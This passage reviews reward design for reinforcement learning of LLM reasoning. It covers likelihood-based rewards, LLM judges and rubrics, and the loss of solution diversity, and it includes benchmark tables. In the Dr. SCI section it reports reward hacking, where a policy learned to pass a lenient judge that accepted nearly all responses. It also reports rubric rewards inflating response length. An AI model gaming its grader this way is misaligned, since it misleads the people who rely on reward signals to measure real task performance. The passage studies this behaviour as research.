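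NOVER (2025), another method in this family, uses the geometric mean of the tokens' perplexities ($1/p_t$), according to *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026). DARL, also in this family, adds a reward for diversity.

The choice of formula matters most for long answers. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and a better trace raises the probability of each token from 0.90 to 0.91.

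| Probability of each token | Product | Log-probability | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.00003 | −10.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.91 | 0.00008 | −9.4 | 0.91 |

The product rises by only 0.00005. GRPO would magnify this difference by dividing by the standard deviation, but Zhou's and Kwiatkowski's teams only subtract the average reward of the other traces. In their experiments, a long answer therefore produces almost no update under the product reward.

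### Why VeriFree is equivalent to exact matching

If only one string counts as correct, VeriFree's reward is the expected value of an exact-match reward for the same trace:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q,z)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid q,z)\,\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\} = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid q,z)$$

If the policy has a 30 percent chance of writing the reference answer after some trace, exact matching gives a reward of 1 for 30 percent of samples and 0 for the rest. VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that removing this randomness never increases the variance of the gradient estimate. Removing it also helps when rewards are sparse. If two traces have success chances of 0.02 and 0.01, both earn 0 under exact matching 97 percent of the time, whereas VeriFree always gives the first a higher reward.

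The equivalence fails when an answer has several correct forms. If the policy puts all its probability on the correct speed but splits it equally among four notations, the reward is only 0.25. In a mathematics experiment, Zhou and colleagues added equivalent forms of the reference answers to the training data and found a slight improvement.

VeriFree's update also includes a supervised term, weighted by the reward, that trains the policy to write the reference answer after the trace. In log-probability methods this term usually has a fixed weight. Zhou and colleagues object that a fixed weight can teach the policy to give answers that don't match its reasoning. If a trace concludes that there are 7 apples but the reference answer is 6, the policy learns to write 6 anyway. VeriFree gives this example little weight because 6 is improbable after such a trace.

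The team trained three base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, a model that checks whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. The table shows accuracy in percent, first for training with the verifier and then for VeriFree.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GPQA |
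|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.0 / 46.9 | 24.5 / 24.8 | 36.4 / 30.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0 / 63.5 | 34.3 / 35.1 | 44.4 / 42.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.9 / 67.2 | 37.1 / 38.0 | 43.9 / 44.4 |

VeriFree does about as well as the verifier on the two broad benchmarks but falls behind on GPQA with the smaller models. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 17.7 percent on GPQA, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so part of its gain under either reward probably comes from learning to give an answer in the required format.

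### The mean probability as a judge of correctness

Yu and colleagues chose the mean of the token probabilities because a single improbable token can dominate their product. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. This tolerance helps when the improbable token is a synonym, but it's a weakness when the token determines whether the answer is scientifically correct. For example, if each word in "the enzyme lowers the activation energy of the reaction" is one token with a probability of 0.9, and a trace reduces the probability of "lowers" to 0.01, the mean falls only to 0.80, while the sentence's log-probability falls by 4.5.

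To test how well the mean identifies correct responses, the team had human annotators label eight responses to each of 100 questions, half from mathematics and half from general subjects. The team then computed the AUC, the chance that a correct response gets a higher reward than an incorrect one, with ties counting as half.

| Judge | General questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.61 | 0.95 |
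| Verifier model | 0.69 | 0.92 |

A rule that never accepted a wrong answer would have an AUC of 0.61 if it recognized only 22 percent of the right ones. Yu and colleagues report that the mean probability improved on the verifier model by at least 20 percent on general questions and 2 percent on mathematics. If these are relative gains, the mean probability had an AUC of at least 0.83 on general questions and 0.94 on mathematics. Even a model with half a billion parameters did better than the verifier. AUC somewhat favours graded scores, since a yes-or-no judge produces many ties. The responses came from a model that had not trained on this reward, so the test doesn't show how accurate the probability remains once a policy is trained to maximize it.

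Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions, with no limit on answer length. TheoremQA tests how well models apply theorems in mathematics and science.

| Training | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.3 | 32.4 | 41.4 |
| Rules | 55.1 | 36.2 | 52.2 |
| Verifier model | 55.4 | 37.4 | 52.1 |
| VeriFree | 53.8 | 36.7 | 47.6 |
| RLPR | 56.0 | 37.6 | 55.4 |

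On GPQA, RLPR's lead over the verifier model is negligible, so its much better AUC didn't lead to better answers there. Its lead on TheoremQA is larger. VeriFree may score lower partly because it is restricted to short answers.

Averaging the token probabilities of the reference answer is essential to RLPR. Replacing the mean with the sequence likelihood lowered the TheoremQA score to 33.5, below that of the untrained model. Leaving out the subtraction of $r_0$ lowered the full method's score to 52.7. Because $r_0$ is constant for each question, it cancels out of the advantages. Its effect therefore comes from the clipping, which gives a reward of 0 to every trace that makes the answer less probable than it would be without reasoning.

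### Crediting equivalent answers

None of these formulas looks at the answer that the policy actually wrote. Conditional Expectation Reward (CER), from Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, does, and it tries to credit answers that mean the same as the reference. For a written answer $y$ and $M$ sampled traces, it is

$$\rho(y, y^*) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(y \mid q, z_j)\,\pi_\theta(y^* \mid q, z_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(y \mid q, z_j)}$$

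This is the average probability of the reference answer over the traces, with more weight on traces that make $y$ probable. One of the paper's examples asks whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference answer is "No". With invented probabilities for three traces, the calculation looks like this:

| Answer | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
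| "It is not deterministic" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.54 |
| "Yes" | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The paraphrase earns as much as the reference answer because the same traces lead to both.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the average CER equals the average exact-match reward, but the two kinds of training still differ. The update treats each CER value as a fixed number, so a rollout that ends in a good paraphrase can become more likely, whereas exact matching would give that rollout no reward.

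CER can also reward wrong answers. In another example, the task was to count the positive multiples of 7 below 1000 that end in 3. The correct answer, 14, earned 0.752, while 13 earned 0.313 and 94 almost nothing. Xiao and colleagues attribute the credit for 13 to its numerical closeness to 14, but 13 is still wrong. CER rewards any answer that is probable after the same traces as the reference, whether or not the two are equivalent. In chemistry, it could give partial credit to the wrong isomer.

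Training on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics gave these scores:

| Reward | 4B, MMLU-Pro | 4B, SuperGPQA | 8B, MMLU-Pro | 8B, SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.9 | 33.5 | 66.2 | 36.2 |
| Rules | 62.3 | 32.6 | 66.6 | 37.7 |
| VeriFree | 58.7 | 29.1 | 65.4 | 35.5 |
| Verifier model | 63.7 | 34.2 | 67.3 | 37.7 |
| CER | 63.8 | 35.2 | 69.7 | 38.4 |

CER leads in every column, though sometimes by very little. Training with CER took 67.4 hours with 16 traces, compared with 57.5 for the verifier model and 45.2 for exact matching. Using four traces cut CER's time to 55.6 hours and kept most of the gain.

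### Meta's comparison on short answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these rewards. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, on four datasets. Two of these, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), contain mathematics problems with short answers. The other two have long answers.

The table shows two percentages of correct answers. The first is for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and the second is for random sampling from the policy's probabilities.

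| Reward | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 42.7 / 41.4 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 38.6 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2 / 41.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 38.7 / 36.8 |
| Mean probability | 44.0 / 38.4 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 / 34.7 | 56.8 / 44.2 | 32.4 / 18.0 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

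With greedy decoding, models trained with any of the rewards do about equally well. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the answers alone, without reasoning, reached only 10 to 18 percent. With sampling, however, models trained with the log-probability reward lose 9 to 14 points, while those trained with exact matching lose at most about one.

The difference comes from how the rewards treat unlikely answers. If the reference answer's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the probability reward drops by only 0.01, but the log-probability drops by 4.6. Training on log-probability therefore teaches the policy to keep some probability on every plausible answer. This lowers its perplexity on the reference answers, a measure of how poorly it predicts them (1 is perfect). For Llama on MATH, perplexity was 2.2 with log-probability, 7.1 with probability and 13.9 with exact matching. But because the policy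 spreads its probability across plausible answers, sampling from it often produces an answer other than the reference.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that JEPO's extra complexity isn't justified because JEPO did about as well as plain log-probability under greedy decoding. With sampling, though, JEPO scored 3.5 to 6.2 points higher in all four comparisons.

Evidence on science is more limited. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model on mathematics and general questions with either a log-probability or a binary reward. The model trained with the log-probability reward scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro (26.3 against 25.1 percent), slightly lower on GPQA (15.4 against 16.7), and higher on the harder GPQA Diamond subset (18.2 against 14.7). All the GPQA scores are below what random guessing would achieve, so they are weak evidence about scientific reasoning.

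A likelihood reward can also supplement a checker that can't verify every answer. Tang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, at least 40 percent of which had answers that a symbolic checker couldn't verify. Their combined method used the checker when at least one rollout in a group passed and JEPO otherwise. It did slightly better than training on the checker alone when graded by the checker together with a language-model judge. Many sets of science questions have a similar mix of verifiable and unverifiable answers.

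### Long answers and vanishing reasoning

For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used about 50,000 mathematical proofs and about 50,000 responses from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. In the next table, the first number is perplexity, which measures how well each trained model predicted the reference texts. The second is the average length of the reasoning trace in tokens, including about five formatting tokens.

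| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.62 / 474 | 3.27 / 226 | 3.85 / 134 | 4.04 / 84 |
| Probability | 3.62 / 470 | 3.27 / 225 | 4.84 / 59 | 3.66 / 17 |
| Mean probability | 3.05 / 9 | 2.78 / 10 | 2.59 / 9 | 2.46 / 15 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 / 9 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 14 | 2.44 / 17 |
| JEPO | 3.04 / 34 | 2.78 / 14 | 2.57 / 15 | 2.45 / 17 |
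| SFT | 3.04 / 5 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 5 | 2.44 / 5 |

The models learned nothing about the proofs when the reward was probability, as expected from the 100-token example. Log-probability only matched SFT, and the models almost stopped reasoning. Their reasoning traces also shrank at first when log-probability was used on short answers, but later recovered. The traces stayed short on long answers, so the training was effectively SFT.

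Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that only log-probability performs well in every setting. The table supports this only weakly, because the results for mean probability are within 0.03 of those for log-probability in every column. Mean probability also did better on short answers with sampling.

The researchers can partly explain the shrinking. They sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions from the untrained model and found that, for a given question, longer traces tended to make the reference answer less probable. Training compares traces on the same question, so it initially favours short ones. Trace length showed no such correlation with the probability reward, which hardly distinguishes between small probabilities.

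A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short traces preserved the length of the reasoning traces but made the predictions worse. The team also tried a warm start, in which the model first learned to write reference answers after its own traces. With this warm start, the traces settled at about 100 to 200 tokens, but the model still only matched SFT.

One hypothesis is that long traces take longer to improve because a single reward is shared among more tokens. This could explain the initial dip and recovery on short answers, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that it doesn't explain why the probability reward causes no dip. The hypothesis also implies that the penalty for short traces should have helped. Another hypothesis is that the model can do the necessary computation internally while it writes a long answer, but a short answer leaves no room for this and so needs a written trace.

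A simpler reason may also be that a proof already contains its own reasoning, and much of its log-probability depends on wording that no reasoning trace could predict. A trace that develops a different proof could even make the reference less probable. In that case the reward discourages the model from taking a different route. The same would apply to a scientific question whose reference answer is a full explanation.

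Tang and colleagues had a more encouraging result on long proofs, where models trained with JEPO predicted the reference texts better than models trained with SFT, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that this training ran about ten times as long as theirs, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Much of the benefit came from the supervised term. When Tang and colleagues removed it, progress stalled at a worse level, although a small weight for this term had worked best on short answers. JEPO also worked poorly on proofs when they divided the log-probability by the answer's length.

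Both teams evaluated long answers only by the probability of the reference text, which is close to what the models were trained to maximize. Neither team checked whether the trained models' proofs were correct.

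## Do judges and rubrics built from references work better on open-ended science?

Unlike most likelihood rewards, a language-model judge reads what the policy wrote. It can accept a paraphrase but reject an answer that replaces "lowers" with "raises". However, it also makes mistakes, and training reinforces whatever it wrongly accepts.

### Verdicts, grades and rubrics

In the simplest design, the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and returns one verdict. The reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

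A graded score allows partial credit. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), the judge is prompted to give a whole-number score from 1 to 10, using the reference as the benchmark for accuracy, completeness, coherence and helpfulness.

A rubric splits the judgement into a weighted list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question after reading the reference answer. The reward is

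$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for criteria labelled Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall, which means avoiding a common mistake.

One example is a physics problem from *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). An ideal heat engine takes in 1,000 J of heat at 600 K and rejects heat at 300 K. Its work drives an ideal refrigerator that moves heat from 400 K to 500 K. The task is to find how much heat the refrigerator releases at 500 K. The engine produces 500 J of work, which the refrigerator uses to draw in 2,000 J of heat, so it releases the sum, 2,500 J.

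The rubric below is invented. Attempt A works through the problem but stops at 2,000 J. Attempt B writes only "2,500 J".

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds that the engine produces 500 J of work | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Uses this work as the refrigerator's input | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Finds that the refrigerator draws in 4 J per joule of work | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Adds the work to the heat drawn in | 0.7 | no | no |
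| States that both machines are reversible | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Doesn't confuse heat drawn in with heat released | 0.9 | no | yes |
| **Rubric score** | | 3.0/4.6 = 0.65 | 0.9/4.6 = 0.20 |
| **Score with a final-answer item of weight 4** | | 3.0/8.6 = 0.35 | 4.9/8.6 = 0.57 |

With the plain rubric, GRPO would reinforce the wrong answer over the right one. Adding an item for the final answer reverses the order.

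To measure how much the reference contributes, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Grade from 1 to 10, no reference | 23.9 |
| Grade from 1 to 10 against the reference | 31.7 |
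| Rubric written without the reference | 32.0 |
| Rubric written from the reference | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Access to the reference adds 7.8 points when the reward is an overall grade and 3.9 when it is based on a rubric. HealthBench scores with rubrics, which probably favours models trained on them. On GPQA Diamond, rubrics had only a small advantage over grading against the reference. The rubric scores in the table come from a version in which the judge reads all the criteria and gives one overall grade, which did better than the weighted sum.

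### Dr. SCI

The largest test of rubric rewards in science is Dr. SCI, a dataset and training method described in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The dataset has 1,006,701 questions in eight subjects, collected from public sources such as MegaScience. Rules can check the answers to 461,000 of them, and the other 545,000 are open-ended. The team discarded 413,000 easy questions that Qwen3-32B had solved in all eight attempts. OpenAI's o3 wrote an average of 14.5 criteria for each open-ended question.

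The reward uses the same weights as Gunjal and colleagues and adds the final-answer item:

$$R = \frac{4\,j_{\text{ans}} + \sum_i w_i\, j_i}{4 + \sum_i w_i}$$

Here $j_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 if the judge finds that the final answer matches the reference answer, and $j_i$ is 1 if the response passes criterion $i$. The judge is Qwen3-4B, which is no larger than the policy.

Chen and colleagues write that the separate item prevents partial success on the rubric from making up for a wrong answer, but the weights don't guarantee this. Their sample rubric, for a question about archosaurs (the group that includes crocodiles and birds), has 14 criteria with a total weight of 11. A response that meets all of them but has the wrong final answer earns 11/15, or 0.73, while one with only the right final answer earns 0.27. Few responses would be so extreme, and they mention an optional gate that generally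 keeps wrong answers at 0.5 or below.

The same example shows how a rubric can inherit a flaw in the question. The question is which plesiomorphies distinguish archosaurs from other reptiles. A plesiomorphy is an ancestral trait, so it normally can't distinguish a group from its relatives. But one Essential criterion requires the response to explain why the traits are plesiomorphies, so a response that corrected the question could lose credit.

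The team first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on a million responses from stronger models, chosen for their varied wording. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using rule-based rewards for verifiable questions and rubric rewards for open-ended ones, and made the questions harder as the model improved. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers. GPQA-general contains the GPQA-diamond questions, rewritten without answer options.

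| Model | GPQA-diamond | GPQA-general |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.7 | 5.6 |
| After SFT | 59.2 | 26.3 |
| After SFT and RL on verifiable questions only | 62.5 | 32.8 |
| Full Dr. SCI | 63.2 | 32.4 |
| OpenAI's o1-mini | 60.0 | 25.8 |

A 4-billion-parameter model that beats o1-mini on both tests is a strong result, but most of the gain comes from supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on 100,000 verifiable questions, without rubrics, gives nearly the same scores as the full method. For a second version of the model, trained to answer without long reasoning, the full method scores 2.1 and 1.6 points higher on the two tests. But the full method also adds the difficulty schedule and more questions, so even this difference can't be credited to the rubrics.

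### Comparing the rewards directly

A better test of the rubric started several runs from the same smaller SFT checkpoint and changed the reward.

| Reward | Training questions | GPQA-diamond | GPQA-general |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| Rule-based answer check | 100,000 verifiable | 52.4 | 20.8 |
| Judge's verdict | 100,000 open-ended | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Plain rubric | 100,000 open-ended | 48.7 | 18.7 |
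| Rubric with answer item | 100,000 open-ended | 50.8 | 23.6 |
| Answer check and rubric with answer item | 100,000 verifiable, 53,000 open-ended | 54.2 | 24.9 |

Adding the answer item to the plain rubric improves results on both tests. The rubric with this item does slightly worse than the rule-based check on multiple choice and better on open questions. Combining the two works best, although that run also had 50% more questions.

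The GPQA-general scores warrant some caution. Another table in the paper gives a score of 24.6, not 16.3, for what appears to be the same starting checkpoint. The same judge prompt is also used to grade GPQA-general and to score the answer item in training, so a model could improve its score by learning which answers pass under that prompt.

The verdict reward made the model worse than before training. In early runs the judge had accepted empty placeholders as answers, so Chen and colleagues told it to reject them, but performance still fell. Across 1,000 responses from the trained model, the reward had a high average and a standard deviation of 0.124, which for a yes-or-no reward implies that the judge accepted about 98 percent of them. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the model doing the task better.

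Two examples show the judge erring in opposite directions. In the first, the model was asked for the medical definition of a leiomyoma and answered "a benign neoplasm composed of smooth muscle cells". The judge rejected this correct definition because it left out details in the reference, such as where these tumours usually occur. It even faulted the answer for not calling the tumour non-cancerous, which is what "benign" means.

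The other question asked what a low haemoglobin level might indicate. The reference lists anaemia, blood loss, chronic diseases and haemolysis. The model named iron deficiency anaemia, vitamin B12 or folate deficiency, and bone marrow disorders, and the judge accepted the answer. Chen and colleagues count this as an error because only one of the four reference conditions appears. But the answer is incomplete rather than false, since all the conditions the model named can cause low haemoglobin. The judge had instructions to require every key point but applied them only to the tumour question.

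The run with the rubric reward improved even though its answer item uses this same judge and prompt. This is probably because the verdict is only part of the reward, and the criteria require specific content that a vague or empty response lacks.

### Long answers and partial credit

With the plain rubric, the problem was length. The average response grew beyond 8,192 tokens within 100 training steps, while the run with rule-based checks averaged about 6,300 and gave better results. Each additional statement is another chance to satisfy a criterion. Chen and colleagues argue that the answer item reduces this behaviour, but they don't report response lengths for it.

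They also blame the narrow spread of the plain rubric's rewards, which had a standard deviation of 0.097, compared with 0.238 when the rubric included the answer item. But GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the more likely problem is that this rescaling magnifies small differences caused by the judge's mistakes on single criteria.

The same pattern appears in mathematics. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, found that after training with a plain rubric, 48.1 percent of a model's rollouts on the AIME 2025 competition kept rewriting and rechecking their steps. Their alternative assigns each criterion to a step and adds the result to the advantage from the outcome reward. This cut the share of such rollouts to 26.5 percent and raised average accuracy by 3.57 points with Qwen3-8B.

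A single score for a whole response often rewards the wrong steps, which is one reason to score steps separately. In a sample of 1,000 solutions, a judge found errors in 18.2 percent of the steps in solutions with correct answers, and no errors in 49.9 percent of the steps in solutions with wrong answers. However, the method compares steps by number, so it may compare the third steps of two solutions even when they do different things.

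Rubrics also require a lot of judging. Dr. SCI uses 14.5 criteria plus the answer item and groups of eight responses, so it needs about 124 judgements for each open-ended question. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives more influence to criteria that better distinguish strong responses from weak ones. This raised the average rubric score by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO on medical, scientific and general rubric sets. A version that judged only half the criteria scored within 0.1 points of GRPO with all criteria judged.

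### Rubrics from technical documents

A rubric can also come from a document instead of a worked solution. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (ICML), Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 documents from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. A 120-billion-parameter model wrote questions about them, each with 5 to 10 weighted criteria. During training, the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives only the question. A 20-billion-parameter judge also receives the source passage and the rubric, and can give partial credit on each criterion.

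The argument for using several criteria is partly statistical. If the judge's errors were independent, averaging ten equally weighted criteria would reduce the noise variance to a tenth. But Bhattarai and colleagues note that shared errors don't average out. A judge that scores answers too highly for using technical vocabulary would probably do so on every criterion.

| Test | Untrained | SFT | Rubric-based GRPO |
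|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score on held-out questions | 26.1 | 41.8 | 71.7 |
| GPQA Main | 25.22 | – | 33.93 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.24 | – | 32.32 |
| MATH | 50.06 | – | 52.88 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.53 | – | 85.44 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's rubric score nearly tripled, approaching that of the 120-billion-parameter model that wrote the rubrics. But the smaller model answered only a third of the GPQA questions correctly. The same judge scored answers in training and on the held-out questions, and the team hasn't checked how well it agrees with people, so some of the increase may be reward hacking.

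The trained model answered 39 more of the 448 GPQA Main questions correctly than the untrained model, which is too many to dismiss as chance. But the untrained model did no better than guessing, so part of the gain may again come from learning the answer format. The study has only one training run and no ablations. It doesn't show that the rubric itself caused the gain, because it has no run with a single overall grade and no GPQA score for the SFT model.

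### Judging the physical model before the calculation

In physics, a solver can do all the algebra correctly and still get the wrong answer because they set up the problem badly. Zhang and colleagues therefore train vision-language models to write a physical model, with the target quantity, constraints, governing principles and equations, before calculating.

A preliminary test supports the idea. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 72 of 400 problems without a written physical model, 80 with one it wrote itself, and 154 with one from a stronger model. But the stronger model's version includes the equations, so it supplies a good part of the solution.

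To build the training data, a language model wrote physical models with the reference solution as a guide. The team kept only those from which another model could reach the right answer, and derived 8 to 12 criteria from each. Separate criteria cover reading the diagram, modelling the system, planning and execution, but the reward combines them into one weighted average:

$$R = R_{\text{rubric}} + R_{\text{outcome}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

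The first two terms each go up to 1, and the last adds 0.5 for following the required format. A wrong answer that meets every criterion therefore earns 1.5, the same as a right answer that meets none.

The full method beat GRPO with ordinary rewards in 18 of 20 comparisons of single-attempt accuracy, across four models and five benchmarks. Both exceptions involve Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest model. Ablations on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over the five benchmarks, show where the gains come from.

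| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.1 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.2 |
| GRPO with the rubric, no SFT | 27.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO without the rubric | 29.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO with the rubric | 30.7 |

The rubric adds 1.3 points after SFT on written physical models. Without SFT, the version with the rubric does slightly worse than ordinary GRPO, possibly because the criteria are useful only once the policy writes physical models good enough to tell apart.

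Two people reviewed 498 of the judge's decisions in this study and agreed with each other on 92.0 percent. The judge matched their final view on 88.2 percent, wrongly passing 37 criteria and wrongly failing 22. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics may not cover valid alternative formulations.

### When extra reward components hurt

*Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) compared an answer-only reward with a denser one that has more ways to give partial credit. Both runs trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 2,268 physics problems. The denser reward adds 0.10 for a final answer in the required box, 0.15 for recognizable units and 0.20 for a fraction that algebra software can read. It subtracts 0.25 for violating a conservation law. The total can't exceed 1.

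| Test | Untrained | Answer only | Extra components |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhyX (multiple choice) | 73.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| PhysReason | 23.9 | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| PhysUniBench | 35.3 | 37.0 | 37.7 |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 39.3 | 45.4 | 40.5 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 25.6 | 19.2 |

Models trained with the two rewards score about the same on multiple choice (78.3 and 78.0), but the simpler reward does clearly better on three of the four open-ended tests. This comparison uses one run per reward. Two further answer-only runs show that PhysReason scores vary a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 6.4 points), while scores on the two olympiad tests vary by less than 2 points, so the olympiad gaps are better evidence.

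In Yang's example of what goes wrong, the correct answer is 19.6 N, and four of eight rollouts find it. One failed rollout answers 42.0 with units and a well-formed fraction, and gets a reward of 0.45. Another makes a small arithmetic slip and answers 19.8, but has no fraction and gets 0.25. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.45 and −0.96, so training penalizes the nearly correct answer more. With the answer-only reward, both advantages would be −1.

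The extra components reordered 14.3 percent of the rollout pairs within groups, and in 87 percent of those pairs both answers were wrong. In a group with no right answer, the entire advantage would come from these components.

The extra components check form, units and consistency rather than similarity to a reference, and a policy can often get these right without solving the problem. The experiment is therefore evidence against partial credit that is easy to earn, but not against rubrics drawn from verified solutions, whose criteria are harder to meet without doing the physics.

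A denser reward isn't always better. Partial credit helps only if higher-scoring wrong attempts are closer to a solution, and rubric scores may track this only weakly. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), judges gave some rubric credit to 94.2 percent of 770 attempts at long biological analyses, but the correlation between these scores and how often attempts succeeded was only 0.36. Very high scores did indicate a better chance of success, but moderate differences in score meant little. This weak correlation matters most on problems the policy almost never solves, where methods such as ExpRL depend on a judge's partial credit.

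## Why might rewarding similarity narrow the solutions a model tries?

Researchers add similarity rewards mainly to learn from failed attempts, but most of these rewards also apply to successful ones. Two correct solutions then receive different rewards if only one resembles the reference, whereas an outcome reward gives both the same reward. But training on outcome rewards alone usually reduces the variety of solutions too, so the similarity reward is applied to a policy that is already narrowing.

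### Outcome rewards already reduce variety

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* uses tasks with several right answers, such as colouring a graph, where a program can tell which solution the model found. It measures variety as the chance that two correct responses contain different solutions. With Qwen2.5-3B, this chance fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of task and three training algorithms. The model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

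The reward doesn't favour any correct solution over another, so the narrowing must come from how the policy samples and learns. A method that appears in 2 percent of rollouts is missing from 85 percent of groups of eight. Those groups can only reinforce other methods, which makes the rare one rarer. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove a version of this, in which a correct solution is more likely to gain probability if the starting model already favours it. They also show that if training includes every correct solution, each one's gain is proportional to its starting probability. That would leave the ratios between correct solutions unchanged, so uneven sampling must cause them to shift.

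In *Beyond Sharpening*, Fan (2026) looks at final answers instead of methods and splits a model's error rate into four parts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, before and after 150 steps of GRPO.

| Source of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling (a lower temperature would remove it) | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| Right answer is the most common one, but not every sample gives it | 16.5 | 11.1 |
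| Right answer appears, but a wrong one is more common | 15.6 | 16.8 |
| Right answer never appears in 16 samples | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| **Total** | **61.2** | **48.6** |

All of the improvement comes from making the policy more consistent on answers it already favoured. The rise in the third row is about six problems, too few to show that minority answers became rarer. The last row is more informative because pass@16 stayed at 83.6 percent while single-attempt accuracy rose by 12.6 points. On a harder set of competition problems, pass@16 fell from 56.7 to 53.7 percent.

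Longer training can narrow the range of solutions further. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. They point out that a model that solves a problem one time in eight is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the policy on fewer solutions.

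This concentration spreads from one problem to others. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted the distinct answers that two models sampled during training. On questions they hadn't yet solved, the models gave fewer distinct answers than they had before training, with the same number of samples. An outcome reward gives no direct signal on such questions, so this drop in variety must come from updates on other questions.

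There is also good evidence that reinforcement learning can reach new solutions. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs solved 96.3 percent of the test set after reinforcement learning, up from 85.7 percent before, with up to 256 attempts per problem. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed on one that the starting model solved. The gap between them was still shrinking as the number of attempts grew, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve. The paper also cites earlier work in which prolonged training helped most where the starting model was weak.

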